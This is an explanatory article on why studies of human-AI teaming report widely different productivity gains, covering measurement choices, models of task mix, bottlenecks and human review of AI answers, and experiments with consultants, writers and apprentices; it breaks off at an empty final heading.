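# Why measured gains from human-AI teaming vary so widely

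## How a gain from working with AI is defined and measured

In human-AI teaming, a person does a task with the help of an AI system, or reviews what an AI system has produced, and the joint result is what counts. Researchers have published several hundred experiments on such teams, along with studies of company records, and the results disagree even on whether AI helps or hurts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer-support agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with an assistant built on GPT-3, a model from 2020. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied coding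 tools from 2022 to 2026 and estimated that agents working alongside a programmer raised lines of code by 741% and finished releases by 20%. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in Kenyan clinics in 2025 wrote better notes with an AI assistant, while their patients fared about the same. The results vary partly because programmers, call centres and clinics differ, and partly because each group of researchers chose what to count and what to compare it with.

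### Person alone, AI alone, team

A complete study would have the same tasks done by the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together, with average scores H, A and T, where higher is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of gain. Augmentation means that the team beats the person alone, so T − H is positive. Synergy means that the team beats the better of the two working alone, so T − max(H, A) is positive.

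One experiment shows how much augmentation and synergy can differ. The researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same, and changed only the task. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Augmentation, the team's gain over people alone, was therefore 14 percentage points for the hotel reviews and 9 for the birds. Synergy, the team's gain over the better of people alone or the AI alone, was minus 4 points for the hotel reviews and 9 for the birds. Without the AI-alone condition, the hotel reviews would have looked like the bigger success, even though the team did worse than the AI alone.

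Most researchers leave out the AI-alone condition. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 of them, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. In those 171, the team did worse, on average, than the better of the human and the AI working alone. None of the four studies in the opening paragraph has an AI-alone condition, so they can show whether there was augmentation but cannot show synergy.

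One reason is the cost of recruiting skilled participants, designing rules for the collaboration and running the AI separately on matching tasks, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes reporting all three results together. But the paper also notes that adding an AI-only run costs very little once a human baseline exists, so cost explains less than it might seem to. Businesses face a different difficulty. Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* that a firm using a human-AI team sees only T, and has to pay for the same task to be done again to learn H or A. They argue that a team is worth keeping only if it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. In the six clinical settings they reanalysed, assisted clinicians did better than unassisted ones but worse than the model alone.

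In some jobs, A also barely exists. The customer-support assistant showed its suggestions only to the human agent and offered none on topics where it had too little training data, so it could not have answered customers by itself. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible measure. That defence is reasonable for the Kenyan clinics but much weaker for software, where some agents now complete tasks unattended.

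### What gets counted

Time per task is the most intuitive measure, and it works well if the task stays fixed. Becker and colleagues had programmers list their tasks before the tasks were randomly assigned to allow AI or not, so that AI could not alter what counted as a task. But time alone doesn't measure quality, and it can be hard to record. When METR, the research organisation behind that trial, ran a follow-up with newer tools, some programmers reported trouble logging their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent was running (METR 2026, February update).

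AI can also change which tasks people take on, so METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers was designed to measure gains in value rather than speed. In one of its examples, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. This saves a lot of time compared with building it by hand. But if the researcher would never have built it by hand, the gain is only the dashboard's value.

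Counting units of output avoids the need to time tasks, but AI can inflate the count. Code can grow longer without doing more, and a programmer can split one pull request (a bundle of changes submitted for review) into several. The measured gain also depends on which unit is counted. For the same kind of tool, Demirer and colleagues found 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests, and 20% more releases. Measures also differ in customer support, though by less. In the one rollout that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, time per chat fell by 8.5% and chats per hour rose by about 15%, while the share of chats resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

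Rated quality, a score given by judges, can be used for tasks that have no single right answer, but polish can mislead the judges. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a problem beyond the model's abilities. Their recommendations scored higher, but the share that was correct fell by 19 percentage points.

Accuracy settles that problem when a right answer is known, but it usually treats all mistakes alike. Two radiologists who are each right 95% of the time are not equally good if one raises false alarms and the other misses tumours. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if that person catches the rare errors that do the most harm.

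People usually want a final outcome, such as a healthier patient, a sale, or a program that somebody uses. These outcomes are slow, often rare, and depend on much besides the AI. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. There were fewer than 200 failures among more than 9,000 patients. But experts who reviewed the notes saw clear improvement in diagnoses and treatment plans. Software has the same gap between the work and its result. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces, but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

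### The same change in different units

Uplift is the factor or percentage by which AI raises speed, output or value, and the number depends heavily on which of these an author means. If AI changes the time a task takes by a fraction *t*, output per hour changes by 1/(1 + *t*) − 1. For a hypothetical 60-minute task that takes 30 minutes with AI, *t* is −0.5, so the time falls by 50% and output per hour rises by 100%.

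| Change in time | Minutes per task | Tasks per hour | Change in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 1.00 | none |
| −18% | 49 | 1.22 | +22% |
| −50% | 30 | 2.00 | +100% |
| −90% | 6 | 10.00 | +900% |
| +19% | 71 | 0.84 | −16% |

Halving the time a task takes doubles the output per hour, so the same gain can be reported as a 50% time saving or a 100% increase in output. Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer, which means 16% fewer tasks per hour, so the slowdown looks a little smaller in the units of the customer-support study. The two measures differ most for large gains, because time savings can never exceed 100% while increases in output have no upper limit. This alone makes gains look larger in studies of output than in studies of time.

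The wording of results adds to the confusion. METR's February update reports "a speedup of -18%" for programmers who had returned from the first trial. This means they took 18% less time, but most readers would take a negative speedup to be a slowdown. METR used the same convention in the original trial, where it defined the result as the percentage change in time and called negative values speedup, acknowledging in a footnote that this was "a mild abuse of language". The word "faster" is also ambiguous. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describes the result of a 2023 experiment with the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot as 55.8% faster, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper describes it as twice as quick. The 55.8% is a cut in time, so a 60-minute task would take about 27 minutes. A reader who took it for a rise in speed would expect about 39.

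Converting time saved per task into output per hour also assumes that people do one task at a time. On that assumption, an 8.5% cut in time per chat would give about 9% more chats per hour, but the support agents handled about 15% more. They often worked on several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have helped them do that.

### How studies build the comparison

Nobody can observe the same person doing the same task for the first time both with AI and without it, so every study needs a substitute for the outcome it can't observe. Randomly assigning people or tasks to AI or no AI creates two groups that otherwise differ only by chance. Becker and colleagues randomized individual tasks. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians, because a clinician who used the assistant with one patient could not realistically forget what they had learned from it when treating the next patient without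 it.

Randomized studies are either laboratory experiments, in which recruited participants do tasks that the researchers set, or field experiments, which randomize within people's real work, including its interruptions and odd cases. By del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' count, gains are roughly 20–60% in controlled settings and 15–30% in the field. The workers and tasks also differ between the two groups of studies, so the setting may account for only part of that gap.

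Firms rarely assign a tool at random, but they often introduce it to different workers at different dates. In this kind of staggered rollout, workers still waiting for the tool serve as the comparison group. At the customer-support firm, only two people could run the training sessions, and within a typical team the share of agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. An event study follows people before and after they adopt a tool and compares them with similar people who did not. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a programmer who had been about equally active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many programmers who seemed not to have adopted AI at the same date were probably using it privately.

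Selection can distort measured gains. It occurs when the people, tasks or studies a researcher observes differ systematically from those left out. In the customer-support data, agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats per hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, a raw difference of 47%. But managers had tended to give access to stronger agents, who were already resolving 2.0 per hour before the assistant arrived. Controlling for date and location lowers the estimate to 24%. Comparing each agent with their own earlier record, and allowing for growing experience, lowers it to 15%.

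Selection exaggerated the gain in that case, but it can also hide a gain. In METR's follow-up trial, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Other programmers declined to take part. METR concludes that its estimate of the speedup is probably too low, and calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup had grown.

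### Confidence intervals and Hedges' g

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. For the 19% slowdown, the interval runs from 2% to 39%, or from 61 to 83 minutes on the invented task. For the returning programmers, it runs from 38% less time to 9% more, or from 37 to 65 minutes. The second range includes 60 minutes, so those data are compatible with no change.

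A result can be compatible with no change without showing that there was no effect. In the Kenyan trial, the odds of treatment failure with the assistant were 0.77 times the odds without it after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant. The interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a small harm and also with odds that are nearly halved.

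Pooling such results requires a common scale, and the usual one is Hedges' g. It divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within the groups vary, and then shrinks the answer slightly to correct for small samples:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{M_{\text{team}} - M_{\text{alone}}}{SD}$$

Here *M* is a group's average and *J* is the correction, a number just under 1. Researchers flip the sign for measures such as time, where lower is better. Suppose people working alone average 60 minutes and teams average 50. If individuals typically vary by 20 minutes, g is about 0.5. If they vary by 5 minutes, the same 10-minute saving gives a g of about 2.

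Because g expresses a gain relative to how much people differ, a study of very similar participants can produce a large g from a small saving. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues report a pooled g of 0.53 for teams against people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team scores at about the 70th percentile of people working unaided. They warn that standardizing does not make gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality equivalent for practical decisions. Converting 0.53 back into minutes or percentages would also require the standard deviation of each study that went into it.

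## Three models of why gains differ

Even studies that had no selection bias and reported in the same units would find different gains from AI. People choose different tasks when they have AI, some stages of their work don't speed up, and people who check AI output can introduce errors as well as fix them. A simple model of each effect shows how far apart two correct measurements can be.

### Changes in the mix of tasks

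AI speeds up some tasks more than others, so people tend to move their time towards the tasks it helps with. METR (2026) uses "old tasks" for what a person would do on a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" for what the same person would do on a typical day with it. New tasks need not involve AI. The distinction gives three measures of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
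- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produce without it, when they are free to choose their tasks in both cases.

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day and, without AI, writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests a day. For the same engineer and tool, the uplift is 33% when measured on the old tasks, which took eight hours and now take six. It is 50% when measured on the new tasks, which take eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI.

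Uplift in value is between 33% and 50%, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, a formula METR tries, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%. The measures differ more as the speedup grows. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document always takes one hour, uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

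The order of the three follows from the options the engineer passed up. In the first example, AI cuts the old tasks to six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of everything and get a third more value. An engineer who picks a different mix must be getting at least that much from it, so uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks. The new tasks would take twelve hours without AI, so in eight hours without it the engineer could have done two-thirds of them, for two-thirds of their value, but preferred the old mix. The old mix was therefore worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, and value cannot have risen by more than half.

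In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the general result from two main assumptions. People divide their time to get the most value, and doing twice as much of every task is worth exactly twice as much. The first assumption fails if people misjudge where AI helps. This is a realistic worry, because the programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial still wrongly believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. The second fails if, say, a team can only use so much software and documentation.

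Such a misjudgement can reverse the ordering. Suppose the engineer wrongly thinks that AI speeds up documents, and so produces six documents and four pull requests. These take eight hours with AI and would take ten without it, so uplift on new tasks is 25%, below the 33% on old tasks. Uplift in value, by the square-root formula, is only 22%. METR mentions that the ordering could also change because people may use a tool today to be good at it next year, and because there is no standard way to divide a working day into tasks.

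Uplift on new tasks is most misleading for low-value tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". *Formal Uplift* describes how one of its authors began building personal apps with the coding agent Claude Code once the model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. Without AI, such software could take an unskilled person months, so the uplift on new tasks is enormous. But he had built almost no personal software before, even with earlier AI tools, which suggests that the apps were never worth much to him. The dashboard in METR's survey is a smaller example.

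Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares this to a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who never bought gold saves nothing on their old shopping. If they now spend 1% of their income on gold, that gold would have cost their entire income at the old price, so measured by their new shopping, they seem twice as rich.

This complicates comparisons between trials from different years. Cunningham notes that the programmers in the original METR trial were mostly not already using AI, while those in follow-up trials will be. The first trial therefore measured something close to uplift on old tasks, while later ones come closer to measuring uplift on new tasks. The measured speedup could rise between trials even if the tools stayed the same.

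### Bottlenecks

The example so far assumes that the engineer can turn every hour saved into more finished work. Usually, somebody first has to review the code, test it, and decide whether to release it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Economists model this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let *X* be the input that AI makes, such as code, and *H* the human input, such as review. If the two have equal weights, output is

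$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Near zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is very large, they are interchangeable. Take σ = 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated from GitHub data, which makes ρ equal to −3. Start with *X* and *H* both at 1, so that output is also 1, and hold *H* fixed. Doubling *X* gives

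$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right]^{-1/3} \approx 1.21$$

Twice the code therefore gives 21% more output, and ten times the code gives 26% more. As *X* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and output approaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26, so no amount of code can raise output by more than 26%.

| Weight on AI-made input | Elasticity | Input doubled | Input × 10 | Unlimited input |
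|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | +21% | +26% | +26% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | +43% | +59% | +59% |
| 0.50 | 1 | +41% | +216% | no ceiling |

The equal weights are only for illustration. In Demirer and colleagues' best fit, the input from the previous stage has a weight of about 0.75, which raises the ceiling to 59%. A ceiling exists whenever the elasticity is below 1.

Software passes through several such stages, and each one shrinks the gain further. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, an unlimited supply of code raises output by 26% at the first stage after coding, 10% at the second, and less than 5% at the third. This could explain why Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller rise in releases than in pull requests. The gain also depends on where a tool enters the chain. Doubling the input to the third stage raises final output by 21%, several times as much as unlimited code at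 the start.

The weakest part of this model is the fixed human input, which Demirer and colleagues call "a significant simplification". A programmer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Cunningham's version of the model lets people move their time to where it is most useful. If half of a person's time goes on the tasks that AI speeds up, and the elasticity is again 0.25, making those tasks twice as fast raises output by 35% instead of 21%. The ceiling rises from 1.26 to about 2.5 times the original output. A study run soon after a tool arrives, before anybody has reorganised their work, could therefore find a much smaller gain than a study of the same team a year later.

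Cunningham also doubts that the tasks AI speeds up are mostly complements to other work. He guesses they are mostly substitutes, such as extra fact-checking and literature reviews that he would otherwise skip. Both accounts can explain why large speedups on tasks produce modest gains overall, and they need not conflict, since review and release are stages of one product while a literature review competes with other uses of the day. But they lead to different estimates from the same data. Suppose AI makes tasks five times faster, and these tasks take up 10% of a person's day once they have the AI. By Cunningham's formula, output has risen by 40% if the tasks are perfect complements to the rest of the work, but by only 9% if the elasticity is 2. If the tasks took up 10% of the day before AI arrived, the gain is 9% for perfect complements and 40% for an elasticity of 2.

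### Reliance on the AI's answers

The third model concerns accuracy. Suppose an AI answers a set of questions and a person reviews every answer. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. The keep rate *r* is the share of correct AI answers that the reviewer leaves correct, and the correction rate *c* is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer turns into right ones. The accuracy of the team is then

$$T = a\,r + (1-a)\,c$$

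Suppose a reviewer with r = 0.95 and c = 0.30 checks an AI's answers to 1,000 questions. An AI with 70% accuracy gets 300 of them wrong. The reviewer fixes 90 of these and spoils 35 of the 700 right answers, so review adds 55 correct answers, or 5.5 percentage points. An AI with 90% accuracy gets 100 wrong. The same reviewer fixes 30 of these and spoils 45 of the 900 right answers, so review lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. The result changes because the more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

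The effect of review is the difference between the team's accuracy and the AI's:

$$T - a = (1-a)\,c - a\,(1-r)$$

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point:

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{c}{1-r}$$

Here the right-hand side is 0.30/0.05 = 6, so review breaks even when the AI gives six right answers for every wrong one, an accuracy of 0.857. This break-even accuracy is very sensitive to the keep rate. A reviewer who spoils 1% of right answers instead of 5% breaks even at 0.968, and one who spoils 10% at 0.75. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If fixing a wrong answer does ten times as much good as spoiling a right one does harm, the original reviewer helps until the AI's accuracy passes 0.984.

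The share of AI answers that people accept cannot replace *r* and *c*. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who accept two-thirds of its answers. The team is always right if people accept all the right answers and correct all the wrong ones, but it is right only a third of the time if they accept every wrong answer and reject half of the right ones.

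People who spot an AI's errors equally well can still get different results from working with it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) imagines two people, Avery and Blake, who can both tell perfectly when an AI has misclassified an image. They accept its right answers and classify the other images themselves. Avery's team reaches 82% accuracy and Blake's only 55%, because Blake is worse at classifying images. Both have a keep rate of 1, but their correction rates differ. Two studies of the same AI could therefore get different results just because one recruited experts.

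All three quantities also vary from case to case within a study. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had people check factual statements with help from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When people decided every case and could see the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true, they were right 72.3% of the time, about one percentage point less than the AI alone. They did worst relative to the AI where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. When the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9%, 1.6 points better than the AI alone. In the formula's terms, the AI was above the break-even point where it was confident and below it elsewhere, so whether people improved the result depended on which cases they decided.

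### Reviewers change as the AI improves

Both *r* and *c* are likely to shift as the AI gets better, so measuring them once probably won't be enough to work out the effect of review for every later model.

One reason is that checking takes effort and is useful only when there is an error to find. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study reviewers who never change a right answer to a wrong one (r = 1 in the formula) and who decide how hard to check. If an employer pays them a fixed amount for each correct result, halving the AI's error rate roughly doubles the pay needed to keep them equally careful. Better payment rules based on accuracy slow this increase, but the pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer. An employer who does not keep raising it should expect *c* to fall. Yin and colleagues propose deliberately inserting errors and paying a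 bonus for catching them, since the employer controls how often those errors occur.

Effort can fall too far if people overrate the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who sets up projects for an AI and reviews its output. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. Suppose setting up a project takes an hour, and *t* hours of review fix a wrong output with probability 1 − e^(−t). The AI succeeds 20% of the time, but the worker thinks it succeeds 40% of the time. To maximise successes per hour, the worker reviews each project for about 20 minutes, and 43% of projects succeed. Then the worker switches to a better model that succeeds 25% of the time. The worker overrates it to the same degree and thinks it succeeds 48% of the time. Review falls to about four minutes, and only 30% of projects succeed.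 The worker gets through more projects, but successes per hour fall by 13%.

If the same worker had accurate beliefs, they would get about 4% more successes per hour from the better model. The share of projects that succeed would still fall from 64% to 63%, because the worker would do best to check each project a little less and do more of them. This change would count as a small loss in a study of accuracy and a gain in a study of output per hour.

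Some evidence suggests that people do relax in this way. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them assess job applicants. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the study had 181 recruiters and the AI was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Recruiters with a weaker AI were less inclined to pick its candidate automatically, the institute reports. These were pre-2025 systems, and the size of the effect varies between settings. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's estimate reduced their effort by 9–11%, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this did little harm to accuracy.

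People may also miss a larger share of errors simply because errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells in images. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They missed fewer when cancer was more common, but raised more false alarms. The students had no AI to review, so this is an analogy. If it holds, reviewers of a more accurate AI would correct a smaller share of its errors but also spoil fewer of its right answers, so *c* would fall and *r* would rise.

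The errors stronger models still make may also be harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), language models checked solutions written by other language models. Weaker models made more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, which made their wrong answers easier to reject. Human reviewers may well have the same difficulty, though the experiment did not test them.

These changes push the break-even point in opposite directions. At 90% AI accuracy, the reviewer with *r* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.30 lowers the team's accuracy by 1.5 points. If *r* rises to 0.99 while *c* falls to 0.15, review raises accuracy by 0.6 points. If *r* rises only to 0.97 and *c* falls to 0.10, review lowers it by 1.7 points. Whether review helps depends on how far each rate moves, so researchers have to measure both again for each new model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol,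 a leading model of mid-2026, the best way of combining people and AI on their fact-checking task would be only negligibly better than the AI alone. They made this estimate without new participants and assumed that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o.

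## Controlled experiments on writing and office work

In a typical experiment on office work, people write a document or solve a business problem, and a randomly chosen group is allowed to use AI. Because the researchers set the task, AI cannot change what people choose to work on, whereas in real jobs it does. But the researchers also choose the time limit, source material and marking scheme, all of which affect the measured gain.

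### Short writing tasks

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from early 2023 in which 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation. The tasks included press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Everyone did the first task unaided, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second. The control group took 27 minutes on average, and the group with ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, or about 40%. Experienced professionals graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written them. ChatGPT raised the grades by 18%, or 0.45 standard deviations. Some 10–20% of the control group also used ChatGPT, so these figures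 probably understate its effect on the people who used it.

The participants added little to ChatGPT's output. A third of the treatment group said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they stayed active for only about three minutes on average after pasting in the text, and those who edited for longer did not get better marks. Noy and Zhang also had the evaluators mark raw ChatGPT output. People who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than ChatGPT did alone, so there was augmentation but no sign of synergy.

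These tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well because each fitted into a short prompt and none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. The bonus payments rewarded generic quality, and there was no penalty for finishing quickly. Noy and Zhang list these limits and expect smaller direct gains in the real economy. A writer who had to spend 11 minutes checking ChatGPT's facts would have saved no time. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked enough information about their customers or products.

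In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland report broadly similar results for work with documents, with answers 17% better and completion time improved by 34%. They also set data-analysis tasks, and describe the evidence across the two kinds of work as mixed.

### A product launch, marked by people and by GPT-4

The best-known experiment on office work took place at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 BCG consultants with the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. The results first circulated in September 2023 and appeared in a journal only in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The model tested is therefore more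 than three years old, despite the recent publication date.

The researchers assigned each consultant to one of two sets of tasks. Within each set, some consultants had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short course in writing prompts. The first set, given to 385 consultants, was 18 steps in launching a new shoe, from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work well from simple prompts. Consultants with AI completed 91–93% of the steps, compared with 82% for those without it, and reached the last step in 23–28% less time.

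Reported gains in quality range from 17% to 40%. The 40% comes from BCG's own summary. In the journal version, human graders put the gain at 30% with GPT-4 alone and 34% with the course as well, while GPT-4 as grader put them at 17% and 19%. GPT-4's percentages are lower mostly because it gave the control group a higher average score, 7.1 out of 10 compared with 4.4 from the human graders. Both gave AI users a similar number of extra points, 1.3 to 1.5 from the humans and 1.2 to 1.3 from GPT-4, but dividing by the higher baseline nearly halves the percentage.

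### Fluent answers that are wrong

The other 373 consultants had to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the interview notes that came with it contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4, given the instructions and the files, would reach the wrong conclusion.

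| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time, in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |

The groups that gave the most coherent answers were also wrong most often. The prompting course had raised quality on the shoe tasks, but the group that took it was the least accurate on this task, although an 11-point gap between two groups of about 120 people could be due to chance.

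The abstract of the journal paper reports this loss as 19%, while BCG reports it as 23%. Both figures describe the same fall in accuracy across the two AI groups, from 84.5% to about 65%. The drop is 19 percentage points, or 23% of the starting level.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary of AI ability a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. The researchers chose the problem that produced the 19-point loss because GPT-4 got it wrong, and the shoe tasks because GPT-4 did them well, so the loss doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. The average effect on a consultant's work would depend on how often each kind of task comes up. Newer models may well solve this problem, but the experiment shows that highly trained people, working in their own field, could not reliably tell when to distrust the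 model.

The result looks better if the consultants are seen as overseeing GPT-4. If GPT-4 alone would have given the wrong recommendation every time, as the researchers intended, the consultants' 65% accuracy would be the rate at which they corrected it. They would have scored 19 points lower than people without AI and 65 points higher than GPT-4 alone. This is only a rough reading, since the consultants worked with GPT-4 from the start and were not reviewing a finished answer.

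### Individuals and teams

The consultants and the professionals in Noy and Zhang's study worked alone and had everything they needed. Most office workers can also ask a colleague, and often have to wait for one. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) compared AI with a human colleague at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Randomly chosen individuals and pairs had access to a tool built on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July session.

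Expert graders scored each proposal from 1 to 10. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. But AI added only about 0.15 standard deviations to the work of a pair, and this could be chance (p = 0.24). If AI partly does what a colleague would do, an experiment on people working alone will overstate what it adds in an office where people already consult each other. The estimates are too imprecise to show by how much.

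The workshop also removed much of the waiting that slows real projects. Senior executives had told the researchers that it was hard to find time to bring the two departments together, but in the experiment both people were put on a call. In a real project, waiting for a colleague would make any time saved on drafting a smaller share of the total. However, somebody who can ask an AI instead of arranging a meeting would avoid the wait, and a one-day workshop would not measure that gain either.

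A more serious worry is that graders may have rewarded polished writing. Individuals without AI wrote about 380 words, and those with AI about 890. The researchers found that longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI, and that allowing for typing errors made little difference. Neither check rules out a preference for fluent, well-organised prose. Two other results are more reassuring. AI users' first five ideas already scored higher, before anyone had turned one into a full proposal. AI also raised scores for novelty and impact but not for feasibility, and graders who favoured good prose would probably have scored feasibility higher too.

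People with AI were worse at choosing among their ideas. They picked their best one about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI and 20% for random choice. But their ideas were good enough on average that the ones they picked were still better than those picked by pairs without AI.

The gain at Procter & Gamble was smaller than the gain on the shoe tasks, but the size of the difference depends on the units. Individuals with AI at Procter & Gamble gained about 10% of the average score, while consultants who had GPT-4 without the course gained 30%, three times as much. In standard deviations, the consultants gained about 2.4, more than six times as much. The ratio is probably larger in standard deviations because each consultant's score averaged 18 answers, which evens out luck and so shrinks the standard deviation. At Procter & Gamble, each person or pair submitted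 one proposal.

### Work beyond people's training

AI may also let people do jobs they otherwise could not do. Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested this in *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026) with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. They gave a randomly selected group paid ChatGPT Pro accounts. The trial received ethics approval in 2025, so the models were from that year or later. Each apprentice did one task from the national curriculum and two that required the skills of an early-career software or network engineer.

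Apprentices with AI earned between 26 and 44 percentage points more of the available marks, which roughly doubled their scores. The gain was 26 to 31 points on tasks beyond their training, and it was largest on a task within the curriculum. Part of the benefit came from apprentices with AI being more likely to hand in a substantive answer, especially on the tasks that the control group found hardest. But among apprentices who handed one in, those with AI also scored higher.

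The comparison probably inflates these numbers. The control group had no internet access, as in a vocational exam, whereas an IT worker without AI could still look things up. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues used a stronger comparison in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. They gave BCG consultants data-science problems outside their skills and trained the control group to use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. The consultants with GPT-4 still scored higher, by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. However, only 487 of the 986 consultants in the trial submitted work, so selection could have distorted these gains.

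The two experiments also differ on what people learned. Brosch and colleagues had apprentices answer four questions without AI after each task, and found that their understanding did not fall and improved on several tasks. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that consultants could answer technical questions better after using ChatGPT. Using it also left them worse than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve, a distinction the earlier BCG experiment had shown to matter.

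### Who gains most

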